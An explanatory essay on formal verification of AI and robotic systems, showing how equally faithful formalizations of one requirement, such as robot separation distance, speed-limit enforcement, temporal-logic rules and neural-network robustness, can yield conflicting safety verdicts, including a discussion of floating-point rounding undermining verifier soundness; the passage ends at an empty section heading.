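# When equally faithful formal models of one AI task disagree on whether it is safe

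## What does it mean for formal models of one task to be equally faithful?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system has a given property, for instance that a program never freezes or that a robot never comes too close to a person. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases that somebody runs, a proof covers every case that its mathematical assumptions allow. According to *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020), Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon apply the technique to hardware and software. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have worked on extending it to systems with machine-learned components, such as self-driving cars.

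Such a proof is about a description of the car and the street, which somebody has to write. Often several descriptions fit the same safety rule equally well, and they can lead to different answers.

### From a sentence to a verdict

A requirement is a statement in ordinary language of what the system must do or avoid, such as "the robot must stay one metre from people". An engineer turns it into a formalization, or reading, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the requirement means. The engineer also describes the system and its surroundings mathematically. The formalization and these two descriptions make up a formal model. A program then searches for a course of events that fits both descriptions but violates the formalization. This program is often an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The verdict is safe if the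 program rules out any such course of events, unsafe if it finds one, and undecided if it runs out of time or memory.

Wing writes the claim to be examined as E, M ⊨ P, to mean that the system M satisfies the property P in the environment E. For a self-driving car, M is the car together with its vision software, E is the traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings around it, and P is safety. Software engineers have long used a similar formula. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) wrote E, S ⊢ R, to mean that the requirement R follows from facts E about the environment and a specification S of the machine. For Jackson, requirements concern the environment. A lift's owner wants it to arrive at the right floor, but its software only switches a motor and reads sensors, so nobody can show that the software meets this requirement without assumptions about the motor, the shaft and the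 sensors.

Wing's P, M and E each require choices, and *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists the corresponding tasks of formal specification, system modelling and environment modelling as separate challenges. For the robot, P must specify what "distance" means and when it must be at least a metre. M must specify how quickly the robot brakes, how old its sensor readings are, and whether it occupies a point or an area. E must specify how people move, including whether someone may step out of a doorway, how fast, and with arms at their sides or outstretched.

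Robot engineers routinely make these choices. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives the minimum separation distance as a sum: S<sub>p</sub> = S<sub>h</sub> + S<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + C + Z<sub>d</sub> + Z<sub>r</sub>. The terms cover how far the person and the robot move before the robot reacts, the robot's stopping distance, a margin for human reach, and uncertainty about both positions. Two projects simplify this sum differently. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* drops the stopping distance because its framework is designed to keep the robot from having to stop. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* keeps that term but treats the person as a single rigid body, although engineers generally compute a separate distance for each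 pair of moving parts.

Models can also specify the same detail in different places. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) formalizes 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. One requires the robot to stop "immediately" when it loses track of the user. In the formula, "immediately" means at the same tick of a logical clock, which the paper notes does not establish zero delay in the physical robot. The system description specifies how long a tick lasts, so two engineers may write the same formula and still have different models.

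Even a better theory would allow several equally faithful models of one task. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches to giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. It defines a guarantee relative to a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and it explicitly allows a set of models or specifications in place of a single one. According to the paper, how much detail the world model needs depends on the specification and the context of use.

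### What a proof settles

Software can often decide whether a system satisfies a given formalization (conformance), but no procedure can decide in general whether the formalization means what the requirement means (fidelity). Shashank (2026) draws this distinction in *FCP*.

A valid proof shows only that a program conforms to its formal specification, because the verifier is not given the requirement that the specification is meant to express. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which the requirement is to sort a list, but the formalization demands only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies this formula, since an empty list has nothing out of order, but it is useless for sorting. The paper's benchmark contains 182 examples in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, that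 all pass verification even though their English descriptions and formal contracts were deliberately written to disagree.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats a formula as the set of behaviours it allows, and a requirement as the set of behaviours its author intends. The formula is correct if the two sets are the same. No program can compare them, however much computing power it has, because only the requirement's author knows the intended set. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) accordingly separates the standard of equivalence, which refers to meaning, from a computable check that approximates it.

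During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator followed the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not the valve itself. A proof that the indicator matched the current would have been valid even though the valve was open. Jackson, who uses this case, recommends writing a rule, called a "designation", for recognizing what each formal term refers to in the world. For a database term Mother(x, y), the rule "x is the mother of y" leaves open whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count, "natural mother" leaves surrogacy open, and "genetic mother" is about as good as one can do. Jackson concedes that no such rule is perfect, but says it has to be good enough for the world in which the system will operate.

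### One robot, four formulas

In a constructed example, a delivery robot drives down a corridor at one metre a second and must stay at least one metre from people. Someone is standing by the wall with an elbow out. The robot logs its position once a second.

"Distance" needs a designation, and two natural choices are distance to the torso and distance to the nearest part of the body. The rule can be required to hold either at the recorded instants or at every instant, which gives four formalizations in total. All four use the same descriptions of the robot and the corridor.

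| Formalization | What must be at least 1 m | Closest approach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso, sampled | distance to the torso at each recorded instant | 1.20 m | safe |
| Torso, continuous | distance to the torso at every instant | 1.10 m | safe |
| Nearest part, sampled | distance to the nearest body part at each recorded instant | 1.05 m | safe |
| Nearest part, continuous | distance to the nearest body part at every instant | 0.95 m | unsafe |

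The figures are consistent if the torso and elbow are treated as points. At the closest record, the robot is still 0.48 m short of the torso along the corridor and 0.45 m short of the elbow, so the recorded distances are √(1.10² + 0.48²) ≈ 1.20 m and √(0.95² + 0.45²) ≈ 1.05 m. About half a second later, the robot passes the elbow at 0.95 m and the torso at 1.10 m, and by the next record it is moving away.

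A formalization is stronger than another if it allows only some of the behaviours that the other allows, and the other is then weaker. The torso is part of the body, so the nearest part is never further away than the torso. The continuous formalizations cover every instant, including the recorded ones. "Nearest part, continuous" is therefore the strongest of the four formalizations, and "torso, sampled" is the weakest.

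"Torso, continuous" and "nearest part, sampled" are incomparable because each allows something that the other forbids. Showing this takes two witnesses, which are concrete situations that one formalization allows and another forbids. In the first, a person's torso stays 1.30 m from the robot, but their outstretched hand is 0.70 m away at a recorded instant. "Torso, continuous" allows this and "nearest part, sampled" forbids it. In the second, the robot passes 0.90 m from a person whose arms are at their sides, midway between two recorded instants. The recorded distances are both about 1.03 m, so "nearest part, sampled" allows the passage, while "torso, continuous" forbids it.

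Two formalizations are equivalent if they allow exactly the same behaviours, even if they look different. "Every part of the body is at least a metre away" and "the nearest part of the body is at least a metre away" are equivalent, so no witness separates them.

(Readers who go to the literature should watch the vocabulary. Dai and colleagues call a formula "sound" if it allows nothing unintended. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a specification "sound" if it rejects nothing correct, which is nearly the reverse.)

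The ordering determines which verdicts carry over from one formalization to another. A system that is safe under a formalization is safe under every weaker one, and a system that is unsafe under a formalization is unsafe under every stronger one. Had the elbow been 1.02 m away at the closest point, all four verdicts would have been "safe", and the meaning of "distance" would not have needed settling. A verdict is model-independent if it holds under every model in a stated set of admissible models. The actual run has no model-independent verdict across these four. The three-to-one majority is no reason to prefer its verdict, because an engineer could create a majority of any size by adding a formula for records every two seconds, another for every three, and so on.

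Published work on robots measures the distance to a person in different ways. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for robots that drive among people, measures from boundary to boundary, using the robot's footprint and a radius for the human. *Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction* (2018) treats points on the body separately. In its basic scenario, the robot's hand had to stop 0.21 m from a person's nose but 0.26 m from the wrist.

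### Mistakes and ties

A formal model is admissible if a competent reader cannot rule it out from the wording, context and purpose of the requirement. An inadmissible model is a mistake, and we can disregard its result. Admissible models are equally faithful if nothing in the wording, context or purpose favours one over another.

The wording of the robot rule excludes both a threshold of half a metre and a formula that protects only staff. It does not mention torsos, elbows or instants. Context might help if a neighbouring clause defines distance, or if the same document uses "any part of the body" elsewhere. Suppose neither is the case, and the rule's stated purpose is to keep people in the corridor from feeling crowded.

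The rule's purpose then rules out recording once a second. At two metres a second, the robot could hit a person standing midway between two recording points, and the log would record a distance of a full metre both before and after. Nobody could have written the rule with a purpose that allows this. The problem is the long interval, not sampling itself. With a thousand records a second, a robot at walking pace moves about a millimetre between records, and the sampled and continuous formulas differ by less than that.

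With both sampled formulas gone, "torso, continuous" (1.10 m, safe) and "nearest part, continuous" (0.95 m, unsafe) remain. They disagree, but they are equally faithful to the aim of not crowding people, because some people will mind a robot near the elbow and others will not notice it. If the aim were to prevent injury, a hand would matter as well as a chest, so measuring to the torso would be a mistake and the verdict would be unsafe.

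Wing gives a similar example from machine learning, where the meaning of "robust" depends on the model's purpose. An object recognizer for road traffic should identify a car whether or not it has a dent in its side, but one used for quality control on a car assembly line should not ignore dents.

Context can also give a reason to prefer one formal model over another. In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) offer three formulas for "Every student passed some exam". One relates students to exams, another has a single predicate for "passed some exam", and the third adds grades. Without further information, they see no principled reason to prefer one vocabulary. If the sentence belongs to a collection of texts that discusses grades, the formula with grades fits best.

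Formal models of one task can disagree because one is mistaken or because the task description allows more than one valid reading. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) counts both cases in CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming tasks in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Each task pairs an English description with a formalization by a human expert. Using three AI systems, the researchers found 80 of the 161 expert formalizations arguably erroneous. In 13 other tasks, the description allowed a valid reading other than the expert's. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all these findings. Mistakes thus outnumbered ambiguous descriptions by about six to one. Many of the mistakes were mundane. In 15 tasks, for example, the expert had written "P and Q" where "if P then Q" was right. Valid readings differed most often at the edge of the permitted inputs.

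The line between the two is not sharp, however. All three AI systems reported a defensible alternative reading in only 8 of the 13 tasks, and GPT-5.4 tended to call such a reading a bug. The strength of a formalization also depends partly on which system writes it. In a first run, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 22 valid formalizations that differed from the expert's, of which 15 were stronger, one was weaker and six were incomparable. GPT-5.4 more often produced weaker ones, with 12 weaker and four stronger.

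When two models fit a written requirement equally well, asking its author what it means may also show which is more faithful. "Remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 can mean keeping one 2 or dropping both. Lahiri, who gives this example, suggests showing the user a concrete input and output to approve or reject. In a study Lahiri reports, 15 professional developers used a tool of this kind, and the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. Chakraborty and colleagues spent about ten hours over ten weeks asking an expert on the dressing robot what its requirements meant. They learned that "timely" meant within five clock ticks in one requirement and within 30 seconds in another.

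In the corridor example, the reader can ask the author whether it is acceptable that the robot passed an elbow at 95 cm while the torso was 1.10 m away. If the author says no, measuring to the torso then becomes a mistake. Equal faithfulness therefore depends on what the reader has been able to find out. The author may never have thought about elbows, in which case the answer is a new decision rather than a report of what the author originally meant. Sometimes there is nobody to ask, because the author has left or a committee agreed on the sentence without agreeing on its meaning. In that case both continuous formulas remain admissible, and an accurate report on the corridor run has to state both verdicts.

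## How differently do people formalize the same rule?

The four formulas for the corridor robot come from a constructed example. When programmers turn a real rule into software, their programs can differ much more than those formulas do, even when the rule is a single number and the data are precise.

### Speeding tickets

*Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented in 2013 by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. The programmers were computer science students without legal training. Each wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets, using speeds recorded by the on-board computer of a commuter's car during an hour's drive and a second dataset of the speed limits along the route.

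Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The same four academics later wrote that a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets in a one-hour trip. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) adds that the route had at most two police cars on a given day and often none.

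Not everyone worked from the same instructions, however. According to the paper, as quoted in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), one group had to implement "the letter of the law". The researchers also wrote a specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney reviewed for accuracy, and explained it aloud. The full range of ticket counts therefore overstates how much people differ over the same text, because some of the difference came from the researchers' instructions.

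The rest came from assumptions the programmers had to make about whether to tolerate small excesses and whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or many. Suppose a car on a road with a 55 mph limit travels at 57 mph for two minutes, drops to 54 mph for five seconds, then travels at 58 mph for one minute. A sensor records its speed once a second.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
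|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 180 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above the limit | 2 |
| Each run, ignoring drops shorter than ten seconds | 1 |
| Each run more than 5 mph above the limit | 0 |

The first three programs agree that the driver broke the law and differ only over how often. Only the fourth reaches a different verdict, because of its tolerance. The programmers therefore disagree more about the number of tickets than about whether the driver sped. The number does matter when a requirement sets a rate, such as "no more than one violation per thousand hours", because whether a vehicle passes can depend on what counts as one violation.

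Some of these programs are easier to defend than others. The first would issue 360 tickets for the same drive if the sensor took two readings a second. It is hard to think of a purpose for a speed limit that would make the penalty depend on how often the sensor takes readings, so this count is a mistake for the same reason as the corridor robot's once-a-second log. But issuing one ticket or two is reasonable, because the rule "do not exceed 55 mph" does not specify where one offence ends and the next begins.

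The tolerance is harder to classify. The wording excludes it, because 57 is more than 55. But police officers usually allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit, and in the experiment hills pushed the car above it even with the cruise control set exactly to the limit. Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators wrote such laws assuming that enforcement would be costly and lenient. If so, leniency is part of the context needed to read the rule. One could object that the discretion belongs to the officer and is not part of the rule. Whether the fourth program is admissible depends on which view is right, and neither the speed data nor the text of the limit can settle that.

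When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, almost all said no. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that one said yes, on condition that she could build in an exception for herself. This is only weak evidence that the programs were unfaithful to the law, since few drivers want to be ticketed even when the ticket is fair.

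Teams can misrepresent a law when they turn it into software, even with a legal expert on the team. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) had fifteen teams each turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code, with both clear-cut and open-ended provisions, into a tool for giving legal advice to lay people. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Most of the tools, including those from teams with a law student, gave incorrect legal advice and presented the law as stricter than it is. The participants did not notice the errors. When two such tools differ, their developers may therefore be unable to tell whether the statute is open to interpretation or one team made a mistake.

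### Writing formulas

Studies of formal logic make it easier to isolate human error, because each formula has one fixed meaning. Linear temporal logic describes how a system may behave over an endless sequence of moments, called states. Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("at least once, now or later"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). The formula "x U y" means that y eventually holds and x holds until then.

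Engineers use this logic to verify software and increasingly to plan robots' movements. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying how well people understand it after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to the logic contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed it.

The study had four rounds over two years. The first two tested 90 and 57 students on a university course in applied logic, and the third tested 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. In the fourth, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped to distinguish slips from misunderstandings of the logic. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. From the second round on, they also judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. Students and researchers made similar errors,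 and all three tasks produced errors. Translating from English into logic produced the most, and it also matters most in practice because engineers do it whenever they write a specification.

Common errors included misunderstanding F and U, leaving out an F or a G, and adding one by accident, according to a summary in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023). One of the survey's examples shows the effect of leaving out an F. "x1 holds after one or more steps" translates as X(F(x1)). Without the F it becomes X(x1), which requires x1 to hold at the next step. If x1 first holds two steps later, the correct formula is satisfied and the shorter one is violated. The shorter formula is not a defensible reading of "one or more".

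Other sentences do allow two formulas. Another of the survey's examples is "If x1 is ever true at some point, x2 must always be true." It can mean either of the following:

- F(x1) → G(x2): if x1 is true at any time, x2 is true from beginning to end.
- G(x1 → G(x2)): whenever x1 is true, x2 is true from then on.

The first formula is stronger because it rules out some cases that the second allows, such as one where x2 is false in the first state and both x1 and x2 are true in every later state. Greenman and colleagues paired the sentence with a formula of the first form, which is the more literal translation. But x1 and x2 don't stand for anything in particular, so a student can't use the rule's purpose to decide which formula is meant, and one who wrote the second might have understood the logic perfectly.

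Two rules with the same grammar can need different formulas, because a rule's purpose can favour either one. "If someone ever presses the emergency button, the motor must always be off" has to mean off from the press onward, because otherwise the robot could not move even before the press. "If a batch of vaccine is ever used, it must always be refrigerated" has to cover the time before use.

"If" and "when" are ambiguous in much simpler requirements too. "If a person is within a metre, the robot stops" can mean that a nearby person is one reason for stopping, or the only one. A robot that halts in an empty corridor satisfies the first reading and violates the second. "When" also leaves open whether the robot must already be standing still at the moment the person comes within a metre, or may come to a halt shortly afterwards. Similarly, "The robot waits until the door opens" leaves open whether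 the door has to open at all, whereas the formula x U y requires y to happen eventually. Using U here is a choice of reading if the engineer knows this, and an error otherwise.

### Checking formulas

A second person might catch such problems by reading the formula before anyone relies on it. Siu and colleagues tested how well people do this with signal temporal logic, which is related to linear temporal logic but can also express time windows and numerical limits, such as "between seconds 5 and 10, stay below 2 metres".

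The 62 participants saw a grid on which a blue team played capture the flag. Blue had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red opponents, who never moved. Each participant received 30 cases drawn at random from 60. Each case showed a starting position and a specification for blue's plans. The participant chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some plan that satisfied it could lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Every case had an objectively correct answer, and participants earned money for each one they got right.

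Participants were right in 45% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a participant who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%. Participants also tended to approve specifications. They were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. In a safety review, wrongly approving a specification is the dangerous error because the specification may permit an accident.

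Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better (the rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28), but they were particularly prone to overconfidence. Presenting some specifications as indented English text or as decision trees did not significantly affect accuracy, and neither did the length or nesting of the formula.

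Only 13 of the 62 participants counted as familiar with formal methods, so 45% is not an estimate of how well professional verification engineers would do. The task was also harder than explaining what a formula means, since participants had to imagine every plan it allowed and look for one that led to a loss. But a reviewer has to do the same to know whether a specification is safe. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments that suggest why even trained readers make mistakes. When formulas in Z, another specification language, referred to familiar things, computer scientists trained in Z tended to reason informally about those things and overlook what the formulas meant.

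Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, but none had tested the claim on anyone except its authors. People's ability to interpret specifications matters more now that language models write formalizations for people to review, and it limits what an auditor can learn from reading a formula.

### Why errors hide ambiguity

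The capture-the-flag study measured only human error, because people were given the formula and its consequences followed logically. The speeding experiment shows that a plain rule leaves real choices open, but its ticket counts reflect both those choices and errors. A program that issued no tickets might have included a generous tolerance or had a bug. Translations from English into temporal logic can also reflect both when the English sentence has a second reading.

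When errors are common, a disagreement between two people is weak evidence that a rule is ambiguous. Suppose two engineers formalize the same rule independently, each gets it wrong 30% of the time, and a wrong formula never matches the other engineer's. If the rule is clear, they agree only when both are right, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so they disagree in 51% of cases. If the rule has two equally faithful readings and each engineer picks one at random, they disagree in about 75% of cases, only one and a half times as often. A manager who sees a disagreement will sensibly look for a mistake, will often find one, and may never ask whether the rule is ambiguous. If each engineer erred only 2% of the time, they would disagree in 4% of cases under the clear rule and 52% under the ambiguous one, so a disagreement would be strong evidence of ambiguity.

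In many projects, one engineer writes a formula and a colleague reviews it, so there is no second formula to compare. A colleague who interprets the rule differently may well miss the discrepancy if they tend to approve formulas and cannot easily see what this one permits. Both then believe they agree about the rule. Reviewers also make the opposite mistake, as in the CLEVER programming tasks, where GPT-5.4 tended to report a defensible alternative reading as a bug.

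A witness can help to tell a mistaken formula from a different understanding of the rule. If two engineers wrote the two formulas for "If x1 is ever true", we could ask them whether the rule permits a case in which x2 is false at first and both x1 and x2 are true from the second state on. If they agree, at least one of them wrote a formula that did not express what they meant. If they disagree even after talking the case through, they understand the rule differently, and correcting the formulas will not help. It is best to describe the case in ordinary words, without showing either formula, because participants in the study by Greenman and colleagues also made errors when they judged whether a sequence of states satisfied a formula.

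## Can a neural network be safe in one formal model and unsafe in another?

Such disagreements are clearer in neural network verification than in speeding tickets. Researchers publish their formulas and a program checks whether a network satisfies them, so there is less reason to blame a difference in verdicts on a mistake. The verdict can change with the formula for the requirement or with the description of the network or its surroundings.

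### Small changes should not matter

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and computes a score for each class, such as "coat" or "sandal". Its answer is the class with the highest score. During the 2010s, researchers found that changes to an image too small for people to see could change the answer. Engineers therefore want classifiers to be robust, meaning that a small change to the input should not change the answer.

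Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare several formalizations of this requirement. Let x̂ be the original image, y its true class and f(x̂) the list of scores the network gives it. Let d be a distance between images and D a distance between lists of scores. Each formalization sets a condition on every altered image x with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε:

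- Classification robustness: y has the highest score in f(x).
- Standard robustness: D(f(x), f(x̂)) ≤ δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: D(f(x), f(x̂)) ≤ L · d(x, x̂).

Classification robustness concerns only the network's answer. Standard robustness limits how far the scores may move, whatever the answer. Lipschitz robustness makes that limit proportional to the size of the alteration to the input, so halving the alteration halves the limit.

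Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because when d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, the scores move by at most L · d(x, x̂) ≤ Lε. Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness, even when δ = Lε. Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 1 and L = 10, and an alteration of size 0.01 moves a score by 0.5. Standard robustness allows this because 0.5 is less than δ, but Lipschitz robustness allows a movement of at most 10 · 0.01 = 0.1.

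Casadio and colleagues add that some models satisfy standard robustness but not Lipschitz robustness for any L. This is true of functions that jump. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), states that every feed-forward network with standard layers, other than attention layers, does have some constant L, although it may be very large.

Neither classification robustness nor standard robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues show this with two examples in which a network classifies a handwritten digit as a 7 with 51% confidence. In the first, a small alteration lowers the confidence to 49% and the answer becomes 9. This violates classification robustness but satisfies standard robustness if the tolerance is, say, ten percentage points. In the second, the alteration raises the confidence to 91%. The answer is still 7, so classification robustness holds,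 but the 40-point jump violates standard robustness.

Standard robustness implies classification robustness for an image that the network classifies correctly by a large enough margin. Suppose the true class leads every other class by more than 2δ. Under standard robustness, its score can fall by at most δ and another class's score can rise by at most δ, so the true class stays ahead.

A fourth formalization, strong classification robustness, requires the probability of the true class to stay above a threshold η. If η is at least 0.5, no other class can have a higher probability, so classification robustness follows. If η is 0.4, it does not follow, because the network could give the true class, "coat", 0.42 and "shirt" 0.45.

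### One classifier, three verdicts

Casadio and colleagues measured how often real networks satisfied these formulas. They trained four small networks on Fashion MNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. They trained one network normally and each of the other three with an added penalty for violating one of the formalizations. They then checked 200 test images with a verifier called Marabou. The thresholds were ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. Both distances were the largest change in any one pixel or score, and the scores could range from −100 to 100.

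| Share of images that satisfy | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification robustness | Trained for standard robustness | Trained for Lipschitz robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Standard robustness | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100.0% |
| Lipschitz robustness | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Depending on the formula, the network in the last column is safe on every image, a third of them or none. On German traffic signs, a network trained the same way satisfied standard robustness on 97% of images, classification robustness on 4.5% and Lipschitz robustness on none. Ordinary testing would have missed most of these differences. When the researchers tested random alterations instead of seeking proofs, standard robustness held in 100% of cases and strong classification robustness in more than 98%.

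The choice of thresholds explains much of the gap between 100% and 0%. The zeros in the table are for L = 10. With that value and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness lets a score move by at most 1, while standard robustness lets it move by 10. L would have to be 100 to allow the same movement for the largest alterations. The two formulas would then agree completely if scores changed linearly around each image, because a network whose scores move by at most c per unit of alteration satisfies standard robustness when 0.1c ≤ 10 and Lipschitz robustness when c ≤ 100, which is the same condition. Scores in real networks don't change linearly, so some difference would probably remain.

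Misclassified images explain part of the gap between 100% and 34%. Classification robustness depends on the true class and covers the unaltered image, so every image the network misclassifies fails automatically. Standard robustness does not depend on the true class. The paper gives accuracy only for larger versions of these networks, and the one with Lipschitz training classified 86.6% of test images correctly. If the small network did about as well, misclassified images account for about 13 of the 66 percentage points.

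The remaining 53 points or so presumably come from images that the network classifies correctly but can misclassify after a small alteration. Because these images satisfy standard robustness with δ = 10, the true class cannot have led by more than 20 points on the 200-point scale. With a smaller δ, many of them would have failed standard robustness, and the gap would have been narrower. But no choice of δ makes the two formulas equivalent, because classification robustness never limits a rise in confidence and standard robustness always allows the answer to change when the lead is small enough.

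### Which formula fits the requirement?

The requirement that "small changes should not matter" does not specify what the changes should not affect. If a warehouse sorts clothes by the network's answer and discards the scores, a jump in confidence from 51% to 91% is harmless. If a doctor reads the confidence figure before deciding on a biopsy, the same jump could do harm even if the answer stays the same. Without knowing the use, a reader has no reason to prefer one formula, and each is admissible with suitable thresholds. Requiring images to satisfy every formula would avoid the choice, but no image would pass at the thresholds in this experiment.

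Casadio and colleagues advise against classification robustness because it can contradict itself. Suppose two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, so a network would have to give it both labels to satisfy the formula, which is impossible. They also object to formulas that use the true label, since these penalize a network for being wrong even where it is stable. But they find classification robustness the easiest formula to interpret and Lipschitz robustness the hardest. To set L, an engineer has to decide how far the scores may move per unit of change in the pixels, and there is rarely any basis for choosing that number.

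The second objection disappears if the formula refers to the network's own answer for the original image instead of the true label. Brau and colleagues define robustness this way and point out that a proof of it shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, also describe robustness tasks from the field's annual competition in which a counterexample is an altered input that the network assigns to a different class from the original input.

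This work uses the Lipschitz constant as a means of proof, no longer as the requirement. If the winning score leads by more than the scores can move, the answer cannot change. For classifiers, convention now favours the formula about answers, which a reader can count as context. That convention does not cover networks that have no classes. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) used Lipschitz robustness as a requirement for a controller whose output is a number, the position of a small glider's centre of mass.

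Even people who agree on the formula must still choose ε, the largest input change the network has to tolerate. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a network for aircraft collision avoidance around five arbitrary inputs. The network was robust to changes of 0.025 around one of them, but not to changes of 0.05. They concluded that acceptable thresholds would have to be set separately for each input.

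### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers describe a network as a function on exact real numbers. The computer that runs it stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, which is called floating-point arithmetic. The double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits. It can represent 2<sup>53</sup>, which is about nine quadrillion, and 2<sup>53</sup> + 2, but not the odd number in between. The order of a calculation therefore matters:

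- (2<sup>53</sup> + 1) − 2<sup>53</sup> = 0, because 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 rounds to 2<sup>53</sup>.
- (2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup>) + 1 = 1.

With exact numbers the result is 1 both times. If a rule requires the result to be above zero, the calculation is safe in the exact model, but on the computer it satisfies or violates the rule depending on the order of addition. A neural network adds up long lists of products, and their order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

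Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. A verifier is theoretically sound if its "safe" verdicts are always right for the exact model, and practically sound if they are right for the network as it actually runs.

Their proof concerns methods that calculate a lower and an upper bound for each result and round the bounds outward, so the exact value always lies between them. For (2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup>) + 1, such a method gives the interval from 1 to 1, which contains the exact answer but not the 0 that a computer gets by adding in the other order. For (2<sup>53</sup> + 1) − 2<sup>53</sup>, it gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both answers.

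Szász and colleagues show that if a computer uses standard floating-point arithmetic and may add in any order, there are always some numbers and some order for which the verifier's interval misses a possible result. They prove this for plain sums of known numbers, and the problem carries over to neural networks because they contain such sums. More elaborate methods that track how quantities depend on one another have the same problem, because for plain sums they reduce to much the same calculation.

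A verifier can get a valid lower bound by adding in the order that produces the lowest result. Simple rules such as adding from largest to smallest do not always find that order, and Szász and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that finding it is computationally intractable in general. If the deployed network always adds in one known order, the verifier can get valid bounds by following that order with the same precision and rounding. The researchers also showed that a network designed to exploit the gap between the two models can mislead every verifier they tested.

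The safety requirement is about the network that runs, which is a reason to prefer the rounded model when it disagrees with the exact one. But there is a different rounded model for each combination of number format, hardware and order of addition, and someone who downloads a network may run it with any of these combinations. If we don't know which one they will use, several rounded models are equally faithful.

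For ordinary networks, the difference is usually tiny. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for inputs that a verifier based on exact arithmetic had wrongly declared robust. In single precision, the format the networks ran in, the search found such inputs on all three networks it covered, but only for alterations between about 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. A search around ordinary test images found none at the sizes people normally test, which are between 0.141 and 0.3 for these networks. Murray notes that this is luck, because the verifier never checks how large the rounding errors are.

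Rounding also makes it hard to tell which verifier is right when two disagree. In earlier editions of VNN-COMP, the organizers accepted counterexamples that met the task's conditions to within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore correctly prove that the original task had no counterexample while another submitted one that met only the relaxed conditions. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that both answers could in principle count as correct.

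Since the organizers changed the rule in 2026, the counterexample's input must meet the conditions exactly, and the organizers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software. If the output also meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample is accepted. If the output misses by no more than 10<sup>−4</sup>, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but its answer cannot be used to penalize a tool that claimed the opposite. Two tools that contradict each other can therefore still both avoid a penalty, but only in these borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues concede that fixing the software version makes the result reproducible but still dependent on the implementation.

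### The price of allowing for rounding

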